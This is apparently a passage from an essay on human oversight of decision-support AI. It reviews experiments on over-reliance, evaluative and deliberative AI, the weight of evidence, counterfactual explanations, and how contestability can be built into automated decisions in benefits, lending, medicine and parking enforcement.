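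His alternative is evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering without recommending one. In his example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin that could be any of seven conditions. The tool highlights the three most likely. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the mark's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then select another condition and compare the evidence.

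Miller bases this design on research showing that experts usually think of a few likely answers quickly and then test them. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph, the trainees who did best settled on an answer early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

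Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where people have time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in bulk. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

A tool of this kind needs some way to measure how strongly a fact supports an option. Le and colleagues use the weight of evidence, which compares how likely the evidence *e* is if a hypothesis *h* is true with how likely it is if *h* is false:

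$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and evidence with a negative weight counts against it. If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, its weight is zero.

Suppose 20% of housing claims are ineligible, and a high income figure for the latest month appears in 60% of ineligible claims and 20% of eligible ones. The ratio of these two rates is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. Before the caseworker sees the figure, the odds that a claim is ineligible are 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 3 raises them to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The high figure counts strongly against the claimant, but she is still more likely to be eligible than not.

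The caseworker then finds an employer's letter about back pay. Among claims with a high figure, perhaps 2% of ineligible claimants and 20% of eligible ones have such a letter. The ratio is 0.1 and its logarithm, the weight, is about −2.3, so the probability that the claim is ineligible drops to about 7%. Because the weights are logarithms, they can be added: 1.1 − 2.3 = −1.2.

Adding them works only if each piece of evidence is new. If a payslip and a bank statement both show the same lump sum and the tool counts it twice, the ratio becomes 9, and the probability that the claim is ineligible rises to 69% instead of 43%.

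The method also needs a hypothesis that is true or false, such as that a claim meets the rules. It can't be used to decide whether to stop a child's chemotherapy, because nobody has a record of how often a symptom appears among children for whom stopping was right. For a decision like that, a tool could at most set out the reasons and how they relate to one another, as an argument graph does. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help people work out how much an outcome matters to those affected.

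### Two experiments that disagree

Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, and a second saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the table, over-reliance means giving the same answer as the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance means giving a different answer when it was right.

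| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The evidence for the AI's answer only | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| The evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between how confident people were and whether they were right, so a lower score is better. People who saw the evidence on all three prices did best and took no longer than the others. But the improvement was small. Someone who was 50% confident in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

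Hiding the AI's answer reduced over-reliance just as much when people saw only the evidence for that answer. But they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported, so they often ignored it and missed correct answers.

Hiding the answer does not remove the model's mistakes. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, so every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. If the three prices are equally common to begin with, anyone who adds up the weights for each price will get the model's answer. But seeing the evidence lets the person discount a piece of it. For example, a model might treat dense hair in a picture of a skin cancer as evidence, and a doctor who knows that the hair is irrelevant can ignore it.

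Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each, such as age and education, and could win a bonus for accuracy. People in the evaluative AI group saw evidence only if they clicked a button.

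| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. The differences in time were clearer, since all three groups with evidence were slower than the two without. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence for every individual. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 facts, compared with 3.1 for people without an AI, so the evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

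Miller was a co-author of the favourable test, while Kornowicz worked independently. The experiments also differed in that participants in the favourable test saw evidence without having to ask for it. But much of the conflict may come from the AIs' accuracy. Anything that weakens an AI's influence is likely to help when the AI is wrong half the time, but Kornowicz's AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases from which he drew his examples.

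If participants in the house-price experiment had behaved the same way with an AI that was right in 75 of 100 cases, those who saw the evidence on all three prices would have rejected about five more correct answers than those who saw a recommendation, and avoided about five more wrong ones. Their advantage would have disappeared, because people who avoided a wrong answer still had to choose between two others. An agency therefore needs to know how often its tool is wrong before it chooses a design.

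### Clinicians and a five-second graph

Experts with real patients may use evidence more carefully than people judging house prices online. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried it with nine infants. To limit the system's influence on treatment, the clinicians saw its prediction only after they had decided what to do next.

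The developers assumed that the clinicians would want technical explanations of the model, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. Then the system gave the second infant a risk of 1% when the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked what in the video had led to that score. The developers also watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying ten seconds of video until they agreed on what they saw. The developers decided to add a simple graph of the risk in each five-second stretch. With the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed that the infant had clenched a fist, and explained that without other signs a clenched fist was usually a coincidence.

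The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The system put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. One clinician first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which went poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

Unlike Miller's proposal, this system gives a prediction and does not set out the evidence against it. The graph was useful because it pointed the clinicians to a few seconds of video they already knew how to judge. But the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the graph made the clinicians more accurate. Nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so two competent judges would agree about most infants anyway.

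### Arguing with the model, criterion by criterion

A person may agree with some of a model's reasons and reject others, but most tools only let her accept or reject the result. Ma, Zheng and colleagues built Deliberative AI (*Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, 2024), a system that lets her dispute the reasons one at a time. They tested it on predictions of whether an American university would admit an applicant. For each of ten facts, such as grades or the strength of recommendation letters, the person first stated how much it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The system then showed the model's figures next to hers, and she discussed the large differences with a chatbot.

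Both sides could change their figures. If the model's figure is *M* and the person's is *P*, the model's new figure is

$$\frac{(1-U)\,M + S\,P}{(1-U)+S}$$

where *U* is the model's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. For example, the model might think an applicant's grades add 13 points to her chances, while the person thinks they take away 5. If *U* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.6, the two figures count equally and the model moves to +4.

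A language model rates the strength of a person's argument on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, so an articulate person may shift the model's position further than someone who makes the same point badly. Any argument that scores above zero shifts that position at least a little. One participant wondered whether the AI had really changed its opinion because of what he said or was programmed to respond that way.

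In the main test, 153 people who had been admitted to American graduate programmes assessed four applicants. The researchers had chosen hard cases, which the model got right only about half the time. People who deliberated with the system were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a second group, who gave an answer and then saw the model's advice with an explanation. That difference was significant, but deliberation was not significantly better than working alone.

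People in the second group made their own judgement first, yet when they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 51% of the time. People who deliberated switched 23% of the time. Their over-reliance was also lower, at 47% compared with 65% in the second group, while both groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

These figures are less impressive than they look. There were only two possible answers, and the cases were hard enough that someone who ignored the model would still have matched its wrong answers about half the time. People who deliberated barely moved their estimates towards the model's. Deliberation may therefore have worked mainly by reducing the model's influence, which helps when the model is no better than chance but wastes good advice when it is accurate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold when the AI is accurate.

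The discussions did expose a bias. The model added 11 points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and took away 4 for coming from Asia. Of the 48 people who deliberated with it, 15 questioned biases of this kind. Someone who saw only the overall prediction could not have noticed them. But five people felt less in control because the system kept prompting them.

There is less evidence about ethical questions. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people how a company should respond to a defect it had not fully disclosed to customers. The nine who had to consult a chatbot considered an average of 2.3 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.9 among those who were not allowed to use AI. The chatbot group did not give significantly more arguments against their own position, and most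 people in every group favoured disclosure. Choi recruited the groups separately and did not assess the quality of the reasoning, so the chatbot may only have given people more perspectives to list.

### A tool that may not refuse

Developers can also limit what a tool does with its result. AllotNet, the model for humanitarian aid, may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. To help the reviewer question the queue, Nowak kept the core of the model to a table of 120 numbers, small enough to read. The system also lists the criteria that counted most in each decision.

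AllotNet's queue ranks each pairing of a household and an aid package by how much need it would relieve per dollar. A household in desperate need can therefore rank below one whose need costs less to meet, and a reviewer who assumes that the households at the top need help most will misread the queue.

Nowak tested the model on a synthetic population because real moral choices have no known answers to check it against. He gave the invented participants fixed moral preferences, generated 104 million responses from them, and checked whether the model could recover the preferences without having seen them. It passed all 16 checks, although he concedes that two were weaker than their titles suggest. The model can evidently recover planted preferences, but the test cannot show what real people would choose, or whether a reviewer with thousands of households to get through would ever depart from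 the order shown on the screen.

A ban on automatic refusals protects people better when there is enough for everyone who qualifies. A housing benefits agency could let its tool approve clear claims and send all the others to caseworkers. A claimant who qualifies might wait longer, but she would still get her benefit. When an aid agency ranks applicants for a fixed budget, a low rank can still mean no aid, even if the tool refuses no one. The agency could at least have reviewers read a random sample of files from the bottom of the list.

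### What to record, and what to hide

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* counts asking people for their reasons for accepting or rejecting advice as a kind of cognitive forcing. It was not one of the three methods in *To Trust or to Think*. Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices only in a separate experiment, because they thought the question itself would change how people decided.

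The person's reasons need to refer to something in the file. A reason such as "March payslip includes three months' back pay" applies to very few cases and a reviewer can check it, whereas "Agree with assessment" could be written about any case.

An agency can also withhold a total score until the person has considered its parts. Nowak designed a survey of people's judgements about aid that works this way. Participants make 27 choices and only then see how those choices score on seven criteria. He has not tested whether this makes people deliberate better. The closest thing to a test is Kornowicz's comparison of evidence alone with evidence plus a recommendation. People did slightly better with evidence alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

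An agency could plant errors to find out whether its staff notice them. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A benefits agency could show its staff a few scores that it knows to be wrong and stop any resulting letters before they go out.

Planted errors might also keep people alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. But a few planted errors reveal little about any one person. If a caseworker catches eight out of ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Researchers plant wrong advice in most experiments on AI assistance. These experiments show how people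 respond to it in a study, but not whether planting errors would keep office staff careful for years.

Override rates are easier to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and two caseworkers each override it 10 times. One corrects nine errors and overturns one correct result, leaving two errors. The other overrides cases at random, corrects one error and overturns nine correct results, leaving 18. Their override rates are identical, so the agency also needs to know which overrides were right. It can learn this from planted errors, or from later outcomes where they become known.

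If staff almost never disagree with the tool, that is a reason to investigate, unless the tool is hardly ever wrong. Setting a target for the disagreement rate would be a mistake, because staff would start agreeing or disagreeing to meet it.

### Slow and unpopular

Many of these methods take time. Deliberation took a median of 236 seconds per applicant, compared with 33 seconds for advice with an explanation and 23 for working alone. At those speeds, a caseworker with 60 files would need almost four hours instead of about half an hour. People also trusted Deliberative AI less than the ordinary version and were less satisfied than those who worked alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

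An unpopular method can still be a good one. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people who saw advice with an explanation felt more confident than those who worked alone, but they were no more accurate. Trusting a model less is sensible if it is wrong half the time. But staff who find a step pointless will get round it by typing the first thing that comes to mind or copying yesterday's reason, leaving the agency with a false record of careful judgement.

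Some methods take little extra time. In the house-price experiment, people took no longer with the evidence on three prices than with a recommendation, and the Norwegian graph directed clinicians to a few seconds of video. An agency can also use the slower methods only for refusals or for cases where the caseworker's first view differs from the tool's output. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment in which the explanation always appeared, but the recommendation appeared only when the AI was likely to be right about that case. People thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less.

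If the agency mainly wants to know whether its staff still form their own opinions, a sample may be enough. The caseworker could record a first view on six of her 60 files, chosen at random, though she may well take more care over those six than over the rest.

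## What makes a decision contestable?

A caseworker who writes down her own view before she sees the tool's score may catch more of its mistakes, but the claimant still needs a way to object to the ones she misses. Most people who write about contestability agree on this, but they disagree about who should be able to object, what they may object to, and how much has to change when an objection is correct.

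### Who objects, and to what

In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues gave an early account of contestability, based on software they were designing to rate how well psychotherapists ran their sessions. They feared that managers would use the ratings as a crude way to judge staff, so they wanted therapists to be able to trace a rating to the evidence behind it and record that they disagreed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) points out that the therapists were both the tool's expert users and the people it judged. With a benefits tool, the user is the caseworker and the person judged is the claimant, and what helps one may not help the other.

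In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan focus mainly on expert users, such as lawyers whose software picks out the documents relevant to a lawsuit. They use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge a machine's predictions, and they want professionals to be able to do this as they work rather than through a separate complaints procedure. They doubt that explanations are enough. If a model uses 500 facts to predict that a patient has a high risk of breast cancer, her doctor would learn very little from a list of all 500, but might learn more by changing a few of them and seeing how the prediction changes.

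The legal scholar Marco Almada argues in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that the people affected by automated decisions can be properly protected only if developers plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), this includes letting people dispute a system's assumptions before it makes any decisions. For example, a tenants' group could object, before any claimant loses her benefit, to software that treats a lump sum of back pay as monthly income.

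Other writers ask what a challenge consists of. Claudio Sarra (2020) describes it as a dialectical exchange in which each side has to answer the other's reasons, so a comments box that nobody replies to would not count. For Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, a challenger appeals to a norm, such as a law or the bank's own policy, and the decision-maker must also justify the decision by a norm. They designed a program to support such exchanges. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) like the idea but think the program would be hard to use, because someone would first have to write out every relevant norm in logical form and rank the strength of the possible arguments.

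Kars Alfrink and colleagues have the broadest definition. They want a system to stay open to dispute throughout its life, with people able to step in, to protect against unjust or illegitimate decisions as well as mistaken ones. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think this definition is too broad. For them, a decision is contestable if the person it affects gets enough information to support a demand that someone review, correct or revoke it.

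The meaning of "contestability" is no clearer outside universities. In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight proposed ethical principles for AI, including contestability. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contestability or a related idea, such as appeals or redress. Most came from academics and companies, so they show how organisations understood the idea but reveal little about the general public. Submissions typically asked for a person to review AI decisions through the channels that already exist for human decisions, starting with an internal review and then going to an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Very few considered building a means of challenge into the AI system itself.

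The submissions also differed on whether contestability matters for its own sake or only as a means to something else, such as fairness. This difference matters in practice because an organisation that sees contestability only as a means to transparency could publish an explanation, declare itself transparent and offer no appeal.

### One refused loan

Suppose an electrician asks a bank to lend him $20,000 for a van. The bank's software estimates that he has an 88% chance of repaying, and the bank refuses anyone below 90%. He could object on four grounds.

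| Ground | His objection | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The unpaid debt in his file belongs to another man with the same name | A copy of the file |
| Wrong rule | The bank requires two years with one employer, but its policy exempts people who have stayed in the same trade | A copy of the policy |
| Unsound inference | His income fell last year because he took six months off to care for his father, and he is now back on full pay | To know that the fall counted against him, and a chance to explain it |
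| Wrong values | The model lowers his chances because many of his neighbours have defaulted | To know that the bank uses neighbourhoods, and access to someone who can change that |

He could win on either of the first two grounds with a single document, because the bank already accepts that it should use the right file and follow its own policy. The inference is harder to dispute, because a fall in income may well be a bad sign in general and he has to show that it isn't one in his case.

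Objecting to the bank's values is different, because the electrician could accept that knowing where people live may improve the predictions and still think it wrong to refuse him because of other people's debts. He could also object to the 90% threshold. A bank that lends only to people who are almost certain to repay turns away many who would have repaid, and statistics can't determine how many is too many.

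Freiesleben and colleagues make the first three kinds of objection more precise. In their account, the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Since it cannot know who they are, it lends to those whose probability of repaying is above a threshold, and it estimates that probability with a model and the facts on file. The refusal is "epistemically contestable" if the electrician's true facts would put his probability above the 90% threshold. It is "normatively contestable" if he would have repaid, even if his probability really was below 90%. The second label is a little misleading, because the only norm it refers to is the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold decision-makers to the decision-makers' own standards and leave ethical objections to other researchers.

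An electrician who applies for a five-year loan can't prove today that he will repay it. The closest he can get is to bring evidence that the bank never considered, such as a signed contract for three years' work. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also prove that giving an ideal model more facts doesn't make it wrong more often on average. But a real model with no input for contracts can't take this one into account, just as Meehl's equation couldn't allow for a broken leg, so the electrician has to persuade a person that the contract raises his chances of repaying enough to justify the loan.

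### Earning $5,000 more

In its letter, the bank might tell the electrician that it would have approved his loan if his income had been $5,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. To produce one, a program usually searches for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the loan. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the method in 2017 and suggested that it would help people change future decisions and contest past ones. It takes little effort, nobody has to understand how the model works internally, and nearly everyone can follow the result.

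Recourse means changing the next decision, and the letter is reasonably good for that. The electrician could work more hours and apply again next year. He would need to be careful, though, because changing one fact about himself can change others. If he moves to a better-paid job, he gets the $5,000 but goes back to zero years with his employer, and the software may refuse him again.

Offering recourse presupposes that the refusal was right. If the debt in the applicant's file belongs to someone else, the bank's letter in effect advises him to work more to make up for another person's missed payments. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, since both sides accept the decision and look for a way forward. Contestation is adversarial because the applicant suspects a mistake, and the bank may prefer that he doesn't find it.

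The letter also explains the refusal without justifying it. "Many people in your neighbourhood default" might be accurate, but to justify the refusal, the bank would also have to say why it is acceptable to hold his neighbours' defaults against him.

There is also disagreement about who has to prove what. Huang and Grote expect the bank and its developers to show that the model is reliable in general, but leave it to the applicant to find the error in his own case. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden on the organisation that runs the system, which should have to show that the decision was fair. These positions are closer than they look, because Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They ask the applicant only for enough evidence to start a review, which means showing a serious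 possibility of error. The electrician would only have to give the bank good reason to check whether the debt is another man's.

### What the letter leaves out

Whether the letter gives him even that much depends on his ground of challenge.

Counterfactual explanations are poor at revealing wrong facts. Suppose a bank writes to an applicant that he would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. He can't check the income figure the bank has on file, because the letter doesn't state it. If the letter instead said that he needed an income above $50,000, and he already earned $52,000, he would notice the mistake. But neither version would reveal that the bank had recorded a stranger's debt as his. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a woman called Aisha is refused a mortgage because of an error in her debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank should show her the record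 and ask whether it is right. This takes less work than any explanation, and it works for every fact on file.

A misapplied rule can also stay hidden. It may be true both that the electrician would have got the loan with a higher income and that the bank should have exempted him from the two-year requirement. The fact about his income draws his attention away from the exemption he should have had.

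A counterfactual about the right fact can help a rejected applicant dispute the inference behind the decision. If a bank told him that it would have accepted him had his income not fallen last year, he would know to explain the fall. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have given a lower risk if he ate meat. That inference is sensible for most people, since vegan diets often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He has a strong case, provided he knows about iron, anaemia, fatigue and his own illness, and can connect them.

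Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical about using explanations to show that a model has gone wrong. Suppose the electrician learns that an almost identical applicant with $50 more income got the loan. The difference in outcome looks arbitrary, and one of the two decisions may well be a mistake, but the mistake could be the other applicant's acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common types of explanation. Even when people's intuitions about how a model should behave are correct, a conflict with the explanation shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near their case. Different outcomes for similar applicants can also be legitimate, for example when one is 17 and the other is 18.

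Counterfactuals are most powerful against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been accepted" gives an applicant an easily understood reason to demand a review. But banks are unlikely to volunteer it. Many counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, so a bank can disclose the one about income and withhold the one about race. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Advice on how to get a better decision should also mention things people can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age.

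Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might still refuse an applicant if she were white, and still refuse her if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. For *n* characteristics with two possible values each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Sometimes a person needs more than a true counterfactual to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have needed to show that his illness had lowered the score and that it did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might have had no such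 evidence.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put their own questions to the model. The electrician could ask what would have happened without the debt, without the fall in income, or with an address across town. Many people would not know what to ask, so they also suggest a caseworker who knows the model and the law, much as a doctor knows which questions to ask about a headache. The number of questions would need a limit, because with enough answers someone could copy the model or work out private information about other people. Huang and Grote admit that these requirements make counterfactuals much less attractive than they first appear.

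Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test a limited number of alternatives. In addition, they would have the bank report how far equally good models disagree about the applicant. Developers make many choices that the data does not settle, some of them random, so the same process could have produced many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different answers in individual cases. If the bank trained a set of these models, the following would hold for the electrician:

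$$\text{share of models that are wrong about him} \geq \min(\text{share that accept},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

Suppose 60 models out of 100 refuse an applicant and 40 accept him. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40% of the models are wrong about him, which is a good reason for a person to look at his application. This doesn't mean his refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because we can't tell from the count which group is right. But if the bank would have accepted him with a different random starting number, it can hardly claim that the data required it to refuse.

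### Reversing a decision or disputing a system

These proposals would help the electrician get his loan, but not change the bank's use of neighbourhoods. People who favour a broad definition of contestability think it should include the ability to change that use.

The narrow view has several advantages. The electrician needs a van and has little use for a continuing conversation about lending policy. A narrow definition also specifies exactly what the bank owes him, so a regulator can check whether he got it. Freiesleben and colleagues think work on contestability has lacked this precision. Researchers have made much more progress on recourse, which has clear formal definitions. Holding the bank to its own standards is also practical, since most disputes never reach a court and the bank will find it hard to reject a principle it already claims to follow. Huang and Grote add that an ordinary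 applicant can't be expected to assess a whole model. They would rather leave that to experts and give the applicant information about his own case.

Their definition has two gaps. First, it would let a bank provide excellent information and then ignore every complaint, because Huang and Grote treat the duty to respond as a background condition that the law has to supply. Second, they assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automatic. When a person has the final say, the applicant needs to know what that person did with the tool's recommendation as well as how the tool produced it. The person may have misused a good score or corrected a bad one. Huang and Grote say this case deserves its own paper, but it is the usual situation in decision support.

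The best evidence for the broad view is an Australian scheme known as robodebt. For about four years, the government used an automated system to compare welfare payments with tax records and bill people for supposed overpayments. It pressed them to prove they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debts. Lyons and colleagues report that some people appealed to a tribunal and won, in some cases because of faults in the system as a whole. The government cancelled those debts but kept the system running. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action, and by then thousands of people had received bills they never contested. An appeals process can protect a bad system, because officials can point to it when someone asks for reform.

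Some faults are also invisible in a single case. One refused applicant can't tell whether the bank refuses more of her neighbours than it should. Several of the Australian submissions therefore proposed letting groups contest decisions together, and Victoria's information commissioner wanted to extend the right to people an algorithm might affect in future.

A dispute about a system can be useful even when it changes no individual decision. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) gives the example of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where workers had no way to share information about the clients who hired them. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a separate site where workers could review their clients. A worker whom a client had treated badly could use it to warn other workers, even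 if she got nothing back herself.

The agonistic version of the broad view goes further. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that people in a democracy will always disagree about basic values, and that every apparent consensus leaves somebody out. She wants politics to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. On this view, consulting the public once and then treating the bank's threshold as settled would only hide the disagreement. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt applied the idea to machine learning in 2019, arguing that organisations should explore and allow other ways of modelling the same person. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* lists agonistic approaches among the practices that Alfrink and his co-authors recommend.

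Mouffe's theory is more convincing for a benefits agency than for a bank. Citizens have a claim to help decide how the state treats them, and they usually can't go elsewhere, while a private lender may reasonably ask why its customers should debate how it risks its money. Endless dispute also has drawbacks. Claimants need to know the current rules, and the people with time to keep reopening them are seldom the ones in most trouble. The broad view is also easier to fake, because an agency can hold public workshops and change nothing. It is easier to check whether the agency sent a claimant her file.

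I don't think we have to settle on one definition, but it matters which one an organisation claims to meet. A bank that reverses individual mistakes has not shown that anyone can question its threshold, and a city that consults residents about its software may still have no one to correct a wrong parking fine. The two kinds of contestability could support each other with little extra work if every successful challenge led the organisation to look for the same error in other files. When the first claimant wins because of back pay, the agency should search for everyone else who received a lump sum in March, including those who never appealed.

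### When nobody agrees on the standard

The electrician and his bank agree that loans should go to people who will repay them, but two people who dispute a moral verdict may not share a standard for judging it.

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) gives five grounds for challenging a decision by an AI system that is said to make moral decisions: the decision may breach an ethical theory, rest on wrong or incomplete information, go unexplained, have bad results in practice, or leave people unable to correct or override it. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner mistakes a pet turtle for a pest and injures it. The owner and the manufacturer don't need to share a moral theory in this case, because they can agree that the vacuum cleaner misidentified the animal.

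A harder example is a system that has to allocate a life-saving treatment to either a pregnant woman or a famous scientist. Aijaz would let a challenger use any valid ethical theory, provided that it takes in the relevant information and does not just reflect a personal bias. But someone who wants to save the most lives could object if the scientist gets the treatment, and someone who wants to do the most good for future patients could object if the woman does. Either verdict is then open to challenge, and the framework gives no way to decide which challenge should succeed. Challengers also rate how serious each problem is, so the two opponents could rate their objections as equally serious.

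Aijaz argues that a human decision must take precedence over the machine's. This settles the important question of who decides, but the person who overrides the system may be as partisan as its designers. She accepts that some cases have no clear ethical answer and that her framework may fail where no law or guideline applies.

Even without a shared standard, the parties can often narrow the disagreement. Suppose METHAD, the prototype for clinical dilemmas, returns 0.7 in favour of continuing the ten-year-old's chemotherapy, and the parents still want to stop. They can check the figures the doctors entered, since a moral verdict based on the wrong life expectancy is wrong by anyone's standard. They can also ask whether the hospital reached the opposite conclusion about a similar child last year. If it did, it has to point to a relevant difference or admit that one decision was a mistake.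 This argument relies only on the hospital's own standards, as in Freiesleben and colleagues, but it can't help if the hospital has been consistently wrong.

The parents can also ask for reasons that they could accept. Kluttz and colleagues cite an argument by Reuben Binns that organisations should justify algorithmic decisions by common principles, not controversial ones that citizens might reasonably reject. Under this standard, a doctor could not refuse to stop treatment because of their own religion. The standard would not settle how many months of suffering a small chance of recovery is worth, because reasonable people can disagree about that without any of them making a mistake that the others could point out.

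At that stage, the parties can still dispute how the hospital decides. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed in 1997 that when people can't agree on how to ration health care, they may still accept a fair process. In their account, those who decide should publish their reasons, rely on considerations fair-minded people would regard as relevant, hear appeals and revise decisions in light of new arguments, and have someone make sure that all this happens. The parents might lose under such a process, but they would know why and could come back with a new argument. METHAD makes this difficult because its output is a number, with no reasons for giving so much weight to a few extra months of life, so a doctor or an ethics committee has to adopt the verdict and defend it.

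The parents may also deny that the hospital should decide. If the medical facts are clear and only the values are in dispute, they can argue that the decision belongs to them, or partly to the child, and a court may have to decide whether they are right. This objection is much weaker in the loan case, because the bank is risking its own money, and it fails in the scarce treatment case, because neither patient can claim the right to decide for both.

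## How is contestability built into a system?

Someone who gets a parking fine from a camera car has to contest it through whatever route the city has built. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam checks for unpaid parking. Officers drive cars with cameras that photograph parked vehicles, and software reads the number plates and checks them against a national parking register. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photos to see whether the software read the plate correctly and whether the driver had a good excuse, such as unloading. An inspector who is unsure sends a colleague on a scooter to look.

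Suppose a woman stops her van to carry a washing machine into her flat, but the photos show only a closed van, and the inspector approves the fine. Six things must go right for her to get her money back, and a seventh to protect the next driver.

### Following a challenge through

To contest a decision, a person first needs to be told that it was made and that she can challenge it. A fine comes with this notice, but a household ranked forty thousandth for humanitarian aid may never get a letter, so it doesn't know there is anything to challenge. Amsterdam officials told Alfrink and colleagues that people may also not realise an algorithm played a part in a decision.

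Next, she needs the data and the reasons. Amsterdam's appeals website shows drivers the photos, with bystanders and other number plates blurred. Without the photos, she would have to guess what the inspector saw. She also needs the rule on unloading, because the photos show why she was fined but not whether the fine was justified. The city can only give her what it has kept. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) recommends keeping a record of the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules at the time of the decision. If a bank retrains its model and keeps no copy of the old one, nobody can reproduce last year's refusals.

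The third requirement is a channel for contesting decisions. Drivers in Amsterdam have six weeks to appeal online, and a separate service will object on their behalf for free. Without an obvious channel, a driver might write to her district office, which would have to forward the letter to parking enforcement. The officials opposed a special contact point for complaints about algorithms because people can't be expected to know which of their problems an algorithm caused. They preferred to sort complaints internally.

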